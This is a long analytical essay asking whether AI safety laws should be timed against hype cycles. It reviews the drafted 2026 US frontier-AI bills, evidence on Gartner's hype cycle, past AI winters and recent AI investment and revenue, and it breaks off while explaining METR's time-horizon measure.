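# Timing AI safety regulation against boom and bust cycles in technology expectations

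## The timing argument and its premises

Governments that want to limit the harm from a new technology have to choose when to legislate as well as what to require. The United States Congress faced this choice for artificial intelligence in the first week of December 2026. It had three drafted bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and could try to pass one while interest was high or wait for a calmer time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones.

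The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the lightest of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government standards, and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress voted for it in December 2026, most of those measures would therefore take effect in mid-2028, whatever the mood is by then.

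In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer called on Congress to tackle AI safety "swiftly" and to "get it right". The prospects for legislation had changed quickly that autumn. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill was impossible before the elections and probably in the short session after them. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Bills that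 Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again.

A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked proposal can pass. In those September reports, the window depended largely on the election calendar. In the wider debate about timing, the argument is that it depends on interest in AI, which is high but will fall, and that the chance to legislate will fall with it.

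### Five things that "interest" can mean

That way of talking treats interest as one quantity when it is at least five. Expectations are what people believe a technology will do and be worth. Attention is how much the press covers a subject and how often people search for it or name it as a public problem, whatever they believe about it. Investment is the money that companies and their backers put in. Perceived danger is how much harm people think the technology could do. Capability is what the technology can do, measured independently of expectations.

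Expectations and spending can move in opposite directions, as they have with AI, so spending figures are an unreliable guide to expectations. In 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text and images, in the "trough of disillusionment", its term for the period after early excitement fades. BigDATAwire (2025) linked the placement to stalled projects and to Gartner's finding that only 43% of organizations considered their data ready for AI. Yet when Gartner (2025) announced the placement, it described AI investment as "remaining strong". Spending kept rising. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, puts the capital spending that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned for 2026 at about $700 billion, several times what they spent in 2021. In February 2026 a regular survey of fund managers showed record concern that companies were overinvesting.

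Official concern about AI's dangers has also fallen as its capabilities have risen. In 2023 safety was a main concern for many governments, and Britain held an AI Safety Summit that November. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes international meetings turning to sovereignty, investment and adoption in the following years, even as models improved. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* presents the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025 as the best illustration of the shift. Vice President JD Vance told that meeting, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

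Attention to AI in Congress had risen again by September 2026 because of fear. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, linked the rise to AI systems that carry out attacks on their own. Business optimism had not surged in the same way, and on October 1 Gartner (2026) still called the value companies were getting from AI "uneven".

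Investment is a poor guide to capability. In *Bubble Politics*, an undated essay, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that investors cannot bet directly on AI becoming important and can only buy chips, data centers and companies, which track progress loosely. He thinks the stock market overreacted to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which showed that models improve when they use more computation on each answer. In the dot-com crash, too, share prices fell while the internet could still do everything it had done before. The Nasdaq share index lost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, by Ramzanali's account, and 4,800 of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003.

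### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle, a curve with five stages, is the usual picture of how expectations about a technology change. At the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, often before anyone has a usable product. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, publicity produces some success stories and many failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, interest falls because trials produce disappointing results, and some suppliers go out of business. On the Slope of Enlightenment, improved products appear and more companies learn where the technology helps. On the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream adoption grows quickly.

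Gartner offers the model to corporate clients who are deciding when to buy, and its description of the stages does not mention legislatures. The description also combines expectations, attention and money, which all drop together in the trough. Gartner describes the trough as a stage when interest falls, suppliers fail and investment continues only on conditions.

Scholars of hype use a looser account. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes hype as a rise in expectations and attention that is often followed by disappointment and that people can later revive. He also reports the idea that hype creates the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity, which presses people to act quickly. He is mainly concerned there with investors, though legislators could feel the same pressure. Other researchers have called Gartner's model inaccurate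 and simplistic, and some have tested it against the record of past technologies.

### Kinds of safety rule and how they end

A safety rule here means a statute, executive order, agency rule or formal voluntary commitment meant to reduce harm from a technology. The type of rule matters because undoing one can take anything from a single signature to years of work.

To repeal a statute, a legislature has to pass another one through the same chambers and past the same possible veto. A court can also strike a statute down. In the United States, state statutes are also vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law overrides them and leaves them on the books without effect. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate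 AI* (2026). None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws. The federal government can also challenge state laws in court, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them. It needs no legislative vote, and a successor can revoke it the same way. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to speed up the state's new AI-audit laws and to draft recommendations on kill switches and on auditors placed inside companies. The new governor who takes office in January 2027 could revoke the order on the first day.

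Agencies write rules under powers that statutes give them. To withdraw a rule, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a resolution that the president signs, and courts can annul rules. Much of the SAFE AI Act would work through standards that the regulator sets, so a later administration could loosen them without changing the Act.

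A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can drop with some embarrassment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants the leading laboratories to build common standards for monitoring their models, but he also writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". A statute can also rely on voluntary participation. California's SB 813 only creates a tier of approved auditors that developers may use if they wish, so it could remain in force for decades without obliging any developer to do anything.

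Any kind of rule can also weaken while still in force. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage doubts that the European Union's AI Act will have a lasting effect, because its enforcement is vulnerable to political pressure from the United States.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the timing argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies pass through a peak of expectations, a trough and a recovery.
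2. AI does so too, and people can tell at the time which stage it has reached.
3. Safety rules pass mainly near peaks.
4. Troughs undo the rules that legislatures passed at peaks.
5. Capability may still jump during a trough.

Premise 2 makes two claims, and a legislator needs both, because a peak recognized only in hindsight can't help schedule a vote. It is also unclear what would count as a trough for AI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, lie so far in the future that nobody can check them now, and that this sustains excitement for longer than ordinary hype. The hype cycle describes expectations, but legislatures respond at least partly to attention and perceived danger, so premise 3 holds only if these peak together or if expectations alone are enough to make legislatures act. "Undo"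 in premise 4 has to cover revocation, preemption and slow weakening as well as outright repeal. Premise 5 connects the political argument to safety. A capability surprise, a jump that most policymakers did not expect at the time, would do the most harm if it came when rules had lapsed and nobody was paying attention.

Leicht's *Bubble Politics* comes closest to stating the whole argument. Leicht notes that many AI investments are bets on incompatible futures. Investors have backed both a future in which a few countries run data centers for the whole world and one in which every country builds its own. As it becomes clear which future is coming, the losing bets fail and their owners sell. AI companies depend heavily on government support, so a souring public mood frightens investors further, and people conclude that the bubble has burst. Experts who earned their standing by predicting fast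 progress then lose it, and safety policy suffers too because the case for it rests on the same prediction. Leicht expects progress to continue meanwhile, since developers have already secured most of the funding for the next few years of computing power. He predicts that the people who propose rules will lose credibility, but premise 4 also requires that a trough would remove rules already in force.

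### Rival conclusions

People who broadly share this picture still disagree about what to do. Lehane wants Congress to pass a law now, before it adjourns. He asks for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and promises support for bills that OpenAI would not have designed itself. Such a law would regulate OpenAI, among other companies, and OpenAI wants the duties to fall on a handful of leading laboratories. Supporters of acting quickly can point to the last surge of interest. After ChatGPT appeared, Congress spent two years on AI amid wide agreement that something had to be done, but the session ended without a comprehensive law. *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, laments that outcome. Lehane's reason for urgency, however, differs from the one in the timing argument. He fears that capabilities will outpace the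 institutions that govern them, which could happen even if public interest never fell.

Some people who want strong rules also criticize haste. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. If a legislature can pass only one law in each surge, a weak law takes the place of a stronger one until the next surge.

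The case for waiting is older. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviewed the two years after ChatGPT and concluded that safety advocates may have moved too early. They were asking for rules against dangers that had mostly not yet appeared, so the drawbacks were immediate while the benefits lay in the future. Some policymakers came to overestimate how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, advocates who had relied on that threat lost credibility. Opponents of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and they now know each other and which attacks to use. Leicht would have spent the period building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and could speak with authority in the next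 policy window. He advises waiting for tangible risks, which is a little different from waiting for calm. He also acknowledges that anyone who thinks the first window was the only one should have pushed harder, and that his view is less persuasive if capability advances in sudden jumps.

Ramzanali argues that lawmakers should start debating larger reforms now, because he expects Congress to scramble for an agenda after a crash and shelve any reform that takes time to work out. His list includes a new regulator for AI and digital markets, and a law to separate AI models from data centers, modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act that once divided commercial from investment banking. He has a financial crisis in mind and sets aside other kinds, such as a national security incident. In his account, laws pass during the trough, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. The Center for AI Policy had followed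 a similar plan for safety law, according to an exchange under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a forum post on AI governance. It drafted legislation and explained it to congressional offices so that the text would be ready in a crisis. It also urged them to pass the text immediately, without much hope that they would.

Each of these positions needs a different part of the argument to be true. Passing a law at the peak makes little sense if premise 4 holds without exception, because the law would be gone by the time of the surprise in premise 5. Supporters of this position have to believe that some of the law would survive, or that it would achieve its purpose before it was gone. Waiting depends on premise 4 and also on premise 3 allowing enough exceptions for a law to pass later. Preparation doesn't depend on the hype cycle, since it requires no forecast of which stage AI has reached,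 but it does assume that a legislature can act quickly once the surprise comes. Moses points out that in California a new law ordinarily takes effect the following January, and that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

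## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

The timing argument begins with premise 1, that technologies pass through a peak of expectations, a trough and a recovery. If expectations usually collapse after a peak, legislators have a reason to hurry. If expectations usually recover, a legislature that misses one surge can expect another. There is fairly good evidence that collapses are common, but most researchers who have looked for the full cycle, including the recovery, have found it in a minority of technologies.

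### Where the curve came from

Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in January 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner, in a report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Word Spy's dictionary entry *hype cycle* quotes her advice that companies should assess important technologies early in "the inevitable cycle of hype and disillusionment". That August, another industry analyst spoke of a "technology hype cycle" in a newspaper story about Netscape's initial public offering.

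Fenn built the model informally, according to interviews in *After Hype* (2025), a book about the business of forecasting new technology. She noticed a recurring pattern, drew a curve to match it and put technologies on the curve. She drew on John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* for the names of the stages, and also had in mind economists' theories of long waves of growth and decline. Clients liked the picture and asked her for updates. Its reputation grew after a colleague used it in 1999 to predict the dot-com crash. One correct forecast of a peak and a fall couldn't show how often other technologies behave the same way.

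Gartner's claims for the model have varied in strength. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, wrote that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment". They thought the pattern was general because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". They estimated that a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the cycle. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives a shorter time, often three to five years, and acknowledges that "some fall off along the way". In 2025 Gartner still described interest dropping as a technology "inevitably fails" to meet unrealistic expectations, followed by gradual innovation and real understanding. In these statements, Gartner uses "inevitably" for the disappointment but not for the recovery, and gives no figure for how many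 technologies recover.

### Two curves added together

Fenn's curve is the sum of a bell curve for enthusiasm and an S-curve for the technology's maturity. Enthusiasm rises with the first publicity and falls as problems appear. Maturity increases slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Soon after the trigger, the technology has almost no maturity, so enthusiasm determines the height of the combined curve. Maturity determines it years later, once the early enthusiasm has gone. The trough comes in between, when enthusiasm has faded and the technology doesn't yet work well enough to make up for the loss.

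Enthusiasm and maturity have no common unit, so adding them requires someone to choose how to convert one into the other. Enthusiasm might be measured by the number of newspaper articles or the average answer in a survey, and maturity by the speed of a device or the share of companies that use it. Gartner has also changed its description of the vertical axis, which Linden and Fenn labelled "visibility" in 2003 and Gartner now says measures expectations. A technology that everyone has heard of but nobody believes in would be high on visibility but low on expectations. Each technology also has its own scale, so two technologies at the same height may have received very different amounts of hype.

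Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, ran into the problem of units when they tried to derive the curve from data. They used scientific papers to represent early interest and patents to represent the later technology. In their model the total number of papers, C, grows at a rate r while the field is young and slows as it approaches a ceiling, k:

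dC/dt = r × C × (k − C) / k

The number of new papers each year, dC/dt, therefore rises and falls in a bell shape. Inventors build on accumulated knowledge, so the number of new patents each year is proportional to the total number of papers published up to some earlier time. The number of new patents each year follows an S-curve that starts after a delay. Adding the two curves gives the hype curve.

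Papers and patents are different things, so Campani and Vaglio could not compare their heights directly. They set the peak of the paper curve at 1 and the plateau of the patent curve at 0.5, as Gartner's drawings suggest. No fact about papers or patents determines the relative heights, but the choice can determine whether the sum of the two curves has a trough. Suppose the patent curve lags the paper curve by 2/r, where r is the early growth rate of papers. With the patent plateau at 0.5, the sum falls steadily from its peak to the plateau. If the same patents are rescaled so that their plateau is 1, the sum rises to about 1.13, drops to about 0.90 and recovers to 1. In general, the equations produce a trough only if r times the delay is greater than the natural logarithm of 4/a, where a is the height chosen for the plateau.

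Campani and Vaglio mainly tested their model on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens. Research papers took off from 1990 and patents from 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, roughly as the model required, but the combined curve had no dip because the delay between the two was too short. Results were very similar for several other technologies, including carbon-60 molecules and giant magnetoresistance, an effect in magnetic materials. The data are decent evidence that scientific interest in a new field peaks, but not that a trough follows. They also measure only the output of researchers and inventors, who may carry on working after everyone else has lost interest.

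Theorists still lack a framework linking changes in expectations to the pace of adoption. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), which applies the hype cycle to an earlier wave of internet technology, calls for one.

### How a technology gets its place on the chart

Gartner's charts are the largest record of hype, and most attempts to count hype cycles rely on them. By 2019 the company was publishing about 100 charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies. But a chart records where analysts agreed to put each technology, and Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts use different criteria at different stages. They go mainly by the amount of hype early on, then give it less weight as information on performance and adoption comes in. So when a technology moves from the trough to the slope, the analysts are partly judging it by a different measure.

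The Gartner analysts interviewed for *After Hype* called the final placement of a technology on the chart a judgment call. They draw on forecasts, talks with suppliers and clients, press coverage and Google search trends, then argue over the result. One described haggling with colleagues over where a technology belonged, and said that as many as 400 people could contribute to a single chart. Another said that when Gartner had advanced a technology too soon, "We never go backwards." Analysts would leave it where it was and let the market catch up. Gartner has broken this rule at least once, moving two entries on its AI chart backwards between 2023 and 2024, and in October 2026 it again mentioned technologies that its analysts had "repositioned on the cycle". But where analysts follow the rule, the charts will show steady progress from left to right whatever is happening to expectations.

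The charts may also influence what they record. One analyst said that some suppliers change their plans to fit their place on a chart. Another had worked with large American banks that used the charts to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. If enough buyers hold off on a product because Gartner has put it in the trough, the placement itself will cause poor sales.

The model has so many exceptions that it is hard to say what would count against it. Linden and Fenn describe "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging, which reach wide use in two to four years and skip both the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies basically work but attract too few users, and usually stay in the trough for a long time. Others go extinct when a competitor replaces them. "Long-fuse" technologies may take one or two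 decades. A technology can also be at two stages at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope in call centers and in the trough on desktop computers. The model is sensible advice for a company deciding what to buy, but it predicts little about the next technology because it allows for a rise, a fall, both, neither or endless repetition.

### Published cases and energy technologies

*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) is the most thorough check on the model. It reviewed 23 published results on whether particular technologies had gone through a hype cycle. The original researchers reported a full cycle in nine of them, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted four.

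That drop from 39% to 17% involved no new data, which shows how much the result depends on who reads the graph. Most series of news stories or searches are jagged, so readers can disagree about whether a small rise after a fall is the start of a recovery or just noise. The 23 results are also unlikely to be a fair sample, since people who study hype tend to choose technologies that were hyped. A random sample of new technologies would probably contain fewer full cycles.

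Dedehayir and Steinert followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009 and measured how fast each moved along the hype cycle. The average was 0.23 stages a year. At that rate, a technology would take almost 22 years to go through five stages, while Gartner gave five to eight years as normal. Many of the technologies disappeared from the reports before reaching the last stage.

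The figure of 22 years is extrapolated from reports that cover about six years, from 2003 to 2009. The average technology would advance less than one and a half stages in that time, and it might not keep the same pace afterwards. Energy technologies are also slow to develop because a power plant needs sites, permits and a grid connection, and Linden and Fenn had already listed dependence on new infrastructure as a sign of a long-fuse technology. Even so, 22 years is slightly longer than the one or two decades they allowed for the slowest group. Both sides of the comparison come from Gartner, so the mismatch can't be due to a bad choice of outside data.

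Dedehayir and Steinert also checked tidal power, coal gasification and photovoltaics separately. They concluded from their empirical work as a whole that Gartner's reports contained "incongruences". They kept the idea of hype but suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, which might not require the hype cycle itself.

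For anyone timing a law, the speed of the cycle matters about as much as its shape. A technology goes through three steps to get from the peak to the plateau. At Gartner's pace, a rule passed at the peak would have to stay in force for roughly three to five years before the technology was in ordinary use. At the pace of the energy technologies, it would take 13 years, which in the United States means at least three presidential elections.

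### The Economist's estimate

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the investor Michael Mullany, reviews the charts Gartner had published for emerging technologies since 1995. Mullany found that the technologies on the original chart had fared differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, had become commonplace, while emergent computing had vanished. Speech recognition had looked nearly ready in 1995 but took decades more. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

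*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) extended his work by tracing breakthrough technologies through Gartner's data and adding new calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of them go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again.

In a group of 100 technologies, the two estimates would mean that about 20 complete the cycle. Those 20 are the four in ten that come out of the trough, so about 50 must enter it, and the other 30 never recover. The remaining 50 do not enter the trough, and might include quiet successes, quiet failures and technologies that are still on the way up.

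The calculation assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies, although the article doesn't say so outright. It also assumes that every technology that rises out of the trough reaches widespread adoption. If some rise and then stall, more than 50 must have entered the trough for 20 to complete the cycle. Finally, it assumes that the 30 technologies counted as never rising out of the trough won't do so later, though some may only be slow. The result also depends on the estimate of "perhaps a fifth". If 15 technologies completed the cycle, about 38 would have entered the trough, and if 25 did, about 63.

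On these figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering, so neither outcome is certain enough to plan on. The chance that a technology at its peak will fall into a trough is less clear. At least 50 of the 100 technologies reached a peak, because they later fell from one, but nobody knows how many of the others did, so the chance could be anywhere from 50% upwards.

The 50 technologies that never enter the trough include some that legislators care about. The Economist names cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a boom and bust. Individual social networks failed, and people at first doubted that the business could make money, but the number of users kept rising. A legislator waiting for excitement about social media to peak or collapse would have received no signal. Railways and the internet did complete the cycle. Web3 (a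 proposed internet built on blockchains), home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes went from euphoria to disappointment and had not recovered when The Economist was writing.

The article is short and doesn't give the number of technologies in the sample or the rule for deciding that one had failed to recover. It quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who doubted that anyone could say much definitively from "vibe-based data". The figures are best read as rough proportions, but they would have to be badly wrong for the full cycle to be the normal case. Even if every technology in the trough had recovered, only about half of the 100 would have completed the cycle.

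### Missing technologies

Survivorship bias makes the full hype cycle look more common than it is. People easily remember railways and the internet because those technologies succeeded, but they seldom think about ones that did not recover, such as emergent computing. Anyone who tests the hype cycle against the technologies they remember will therefore find that most of them recovered.

Gartner's charts preserve some of the failures, which makes them better evidence than memory, but they also have gaps. Analysts select the technologies they think their clients will find relevant. According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary by a networking specialist, one of Mullany's lessons was that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. In *After Hype*, analysts say they badly underestimated the smartphone, and one of them now uses that mistake as a warning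 to new colleagues. If the charts leave out technologies that succeed quietly, the full cycle is rarer among all technologies than among those on the charts.

Technologies also leave the charts for reasons other than failure. One analyst said that they could now stay for at most three years, to make room for new ones. Under that rule, a technology that took even five years to mature could not be tracked from the first stage to the last. When Gartner dropped "big data", commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled, though companies were using it widely. Researchers will therefore find too few recoveries if they count every disappearance as a failure, but if they exclude all the technologies that disappeared, they will find that nearly all the rest recovered.

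This may help explain a result that points the other way. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja of 151 emerging technologies and reports that most went through all five stages before achieving widespread acceptance. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's estimate of a fifth, or with four cases out of 23. The condition about acceptance may matter, because technologies that never achieved it would count against the model in The Economist's estimate but might be left out of Kaivo-oja's. Kaivo-oja's sample is too large to ignore, but Dedehayir and Steinert rejected more than half of the full cycles that earlier researchers had reported, and Kaivo-oja's result needs similar checking before it can outweigh theirs.

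Work on the model in 2025 was more review than new counting. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature and found that academics and industry viewed the model differently. They listed flaws in the model's method and in how Gartner gathers information, and thought the model oversimplified events, though they also saw some benefits. They mainly called for a mathematical version tested against data, which is close to what Campani and Vaglio had attempted 11 years earlier.

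### Peaks and disappointments

Expectations only have to rise and then fall for a chance to legislate to open and close, so the timing argument does not depend on the full hype cycle. The weaker claim that expectations rise and then fall has better support and a plausible explanation.

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, built a model in which the fall in expectations comes from delay. The model has a shared pool of opinions about a new technology, and the number of opinions in the pool represents the strength of collective expectations. Every opinion is enthusiastic when it enters, because nobody has found the drawbacks yet. Experts check the opinions one at a time, oldest first. They return an opinion to the pool as new if it is still enthusiastic and discard it if it has turned skeptical. The longer an opinion waits, the more likely it is to have turned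 skeptical.

At first every opinion goes back into the pool and new ones keep arriving, so the pool grows and experts take longer to reach each opinion. Once the wait is long enough, opinions start to turn skeptical before an expert reaches them, but they still count as enthusiasm. The experts then reach them one after another, and the pool empties quickly. Expectations overshoot because the skepticism is counted late, then fall fast because much of it is counted at about the same time.

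The model's assumptions guarantee some of this, because no opinion can start out skeptical or turn from skeptical back to enthusiastic. Hashemi and colleagues also deliberately left out the maturity of the technology, so the model can't predict whether a useful product eventually appears. It does give a reason to expect disappointment even with technologies that work, because people talk about anything new before they have had time to find its faults.

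In 2013 van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which is the ability of some materials to carry current without loss at higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. They found hype in all three, but its course differed, and they concluded that the field still lacked a theory to explain the differences. A legislator who knew only that attention had peaked could not have predicted how far it would fall or for how long.

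Ruef and Markard (2010) studied stationary fuel cells, which make electricity and heat for buildings. Attention and expectations fell after a peak, but companies and researchers went on innovating. A measure based on news stories would have put fuel cells in a trough, while a measure based on development work would have found no comparable drop. Research programs often run for years on money already committed, so it is not surprising that they continue after press coverage falls. This matters for premise 5, which holds that capability may still jump during a trough. The fuel cell case doesn't show such a jump, but it does show that work on a technology can continue after the public loses interest.

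Schmoch (2007) found that technologies that depend heavily on science often have two booms in patenting, with a period of stagnation between them. He attributes the first boom to new science and the second to market demand. This is the best support for something like a recovery, because patents cover whole fields over decades and don't depend on Gartner's analysts. But the finding only covers science-based technologies, and patent counts measure what inventors do, so a second boom in patents could happen with little public excitement.

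A more recent patent study, *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024), measured the order in which surprise, suspense and popularity peaked for new connections between technologies. It matches these three to invention, the forming of a field around the invention, and wide use. About 45% of new connections followed that order. Others ran in the opposite direction, from popularity to surprise, and these often involved older, foundational technologies for which people kept finding new uses. The study didn't measure expectations, so it can't confirm or refute the hype cycle. But it does suggest that a foundational technology can surprise people long after it has become popular, when lawmakers may think they already understand it.

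## Whether AI follows the cycle

Premise 2 is that AI goes through the hype cycle and that people can tell at the time which stage it has reached. AI has boomed and collapsed before. But in the boom since 2022, money, business use and capability have changed at different rates, and observers twice announced a downturn shortly before most of these measures rose steeply.

### The AI winters

The founders of AI put dates on their predictions. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped start the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a person can do. Early programs solved puzzles and proved simple theorems. But the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so methods that worked on small examples failed on realistic ones.

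Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report stressed this "combinatorial explosion" and concluded that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised. The council then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its open-ended grants and did not renew a program on understanding speech. Part of the American decline was unrelated to Lighthill's report, because Congress had required since 1969 that defense research serve a specific military purpose.

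The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check customers' computer orders and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation, and DARPA started a large program the following year. But expert systems were expensive to keep up to date, and they gave foolish answers in cases their rules didn't cover. The market for Lisp machines, the specialized computers that ran many expert systems, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper workstations could do the same work. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply at about the same time. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals, and Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in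 1993.

AI capability improved during both downturns while money was short, a possibility stated in premise 5. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended treatments for infections about as well as the university's specialists in a test published in 1979. During the second downturn, a team at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and banks were using the method on checks by the 1990s. The improvement was slow, though, and would hardly have surprised a legislature.

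This history is hard to fit to Fenn's curve, which combines a single burst of enthusiasm with a single rise in maturity, because AI has had at least three bursts, each over a different technique. If AI is one technology that began in the 1950s, it is what Gartner calls a phoenix, but calling it that doesn't help predict when the next fall will come. If every technique gets its own curve, the fit improves, but someone has to decide which techniques are new. In 2025 Gartner's AI chart had generative AI in the trough and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, at the peak, even though most of those agents ran on generative models. A legislator could have used that chart to conclude either that AI was at its peak or that it was in the trough.

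### Money, use and attention since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investment has risen every year since. According to company accounts, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023, $230 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025. Ramzanali's figure of about $700 billion for 2026 also includes Oracle. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

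Business adoption has grown less smoothly. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, 5.4% in early 2024 and about 9% in mid-2025. It later broadened the question, so later figures are not comparable. Consultants' surveys give much higher figures because they mostly cover large companies and count any use in any department. Some evidence for late 2026 comes from suppliers. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

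OpenAI's total revenue grew very quickly and then stopped growing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue at $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

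Annualized revenue is an informal measure that scales up a month's or a quarter's sales to a full year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it does the calculation, and the method can make a large difference. A figure of $70 billion that was circulating in September 2026 included the full value of sales through partners. AI shares fell heavily when a lower figure came out in October, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, although OpenAI's customers had done nothing different.

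OpenAI's plateau is also a poor guide to the industry. Forlini reports that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, got a cool reception, that use of Google's models is growing, and that Anthropic is competing strongly for business customers. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, which Landymore calls the biggest share offering ever. On December 4, as the news about OpenAI pulled down other AI stocks, Anthropic's shares were flat and still 45% above their offer price.

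No comparable data series tracks attention to AI over the whole period. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Congress renewed its attention to AI in the autumn of 2026, at about the time OpenAI's revenue stopped growing.

### Measuring capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known long-run measure of capability, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR hires skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

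p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

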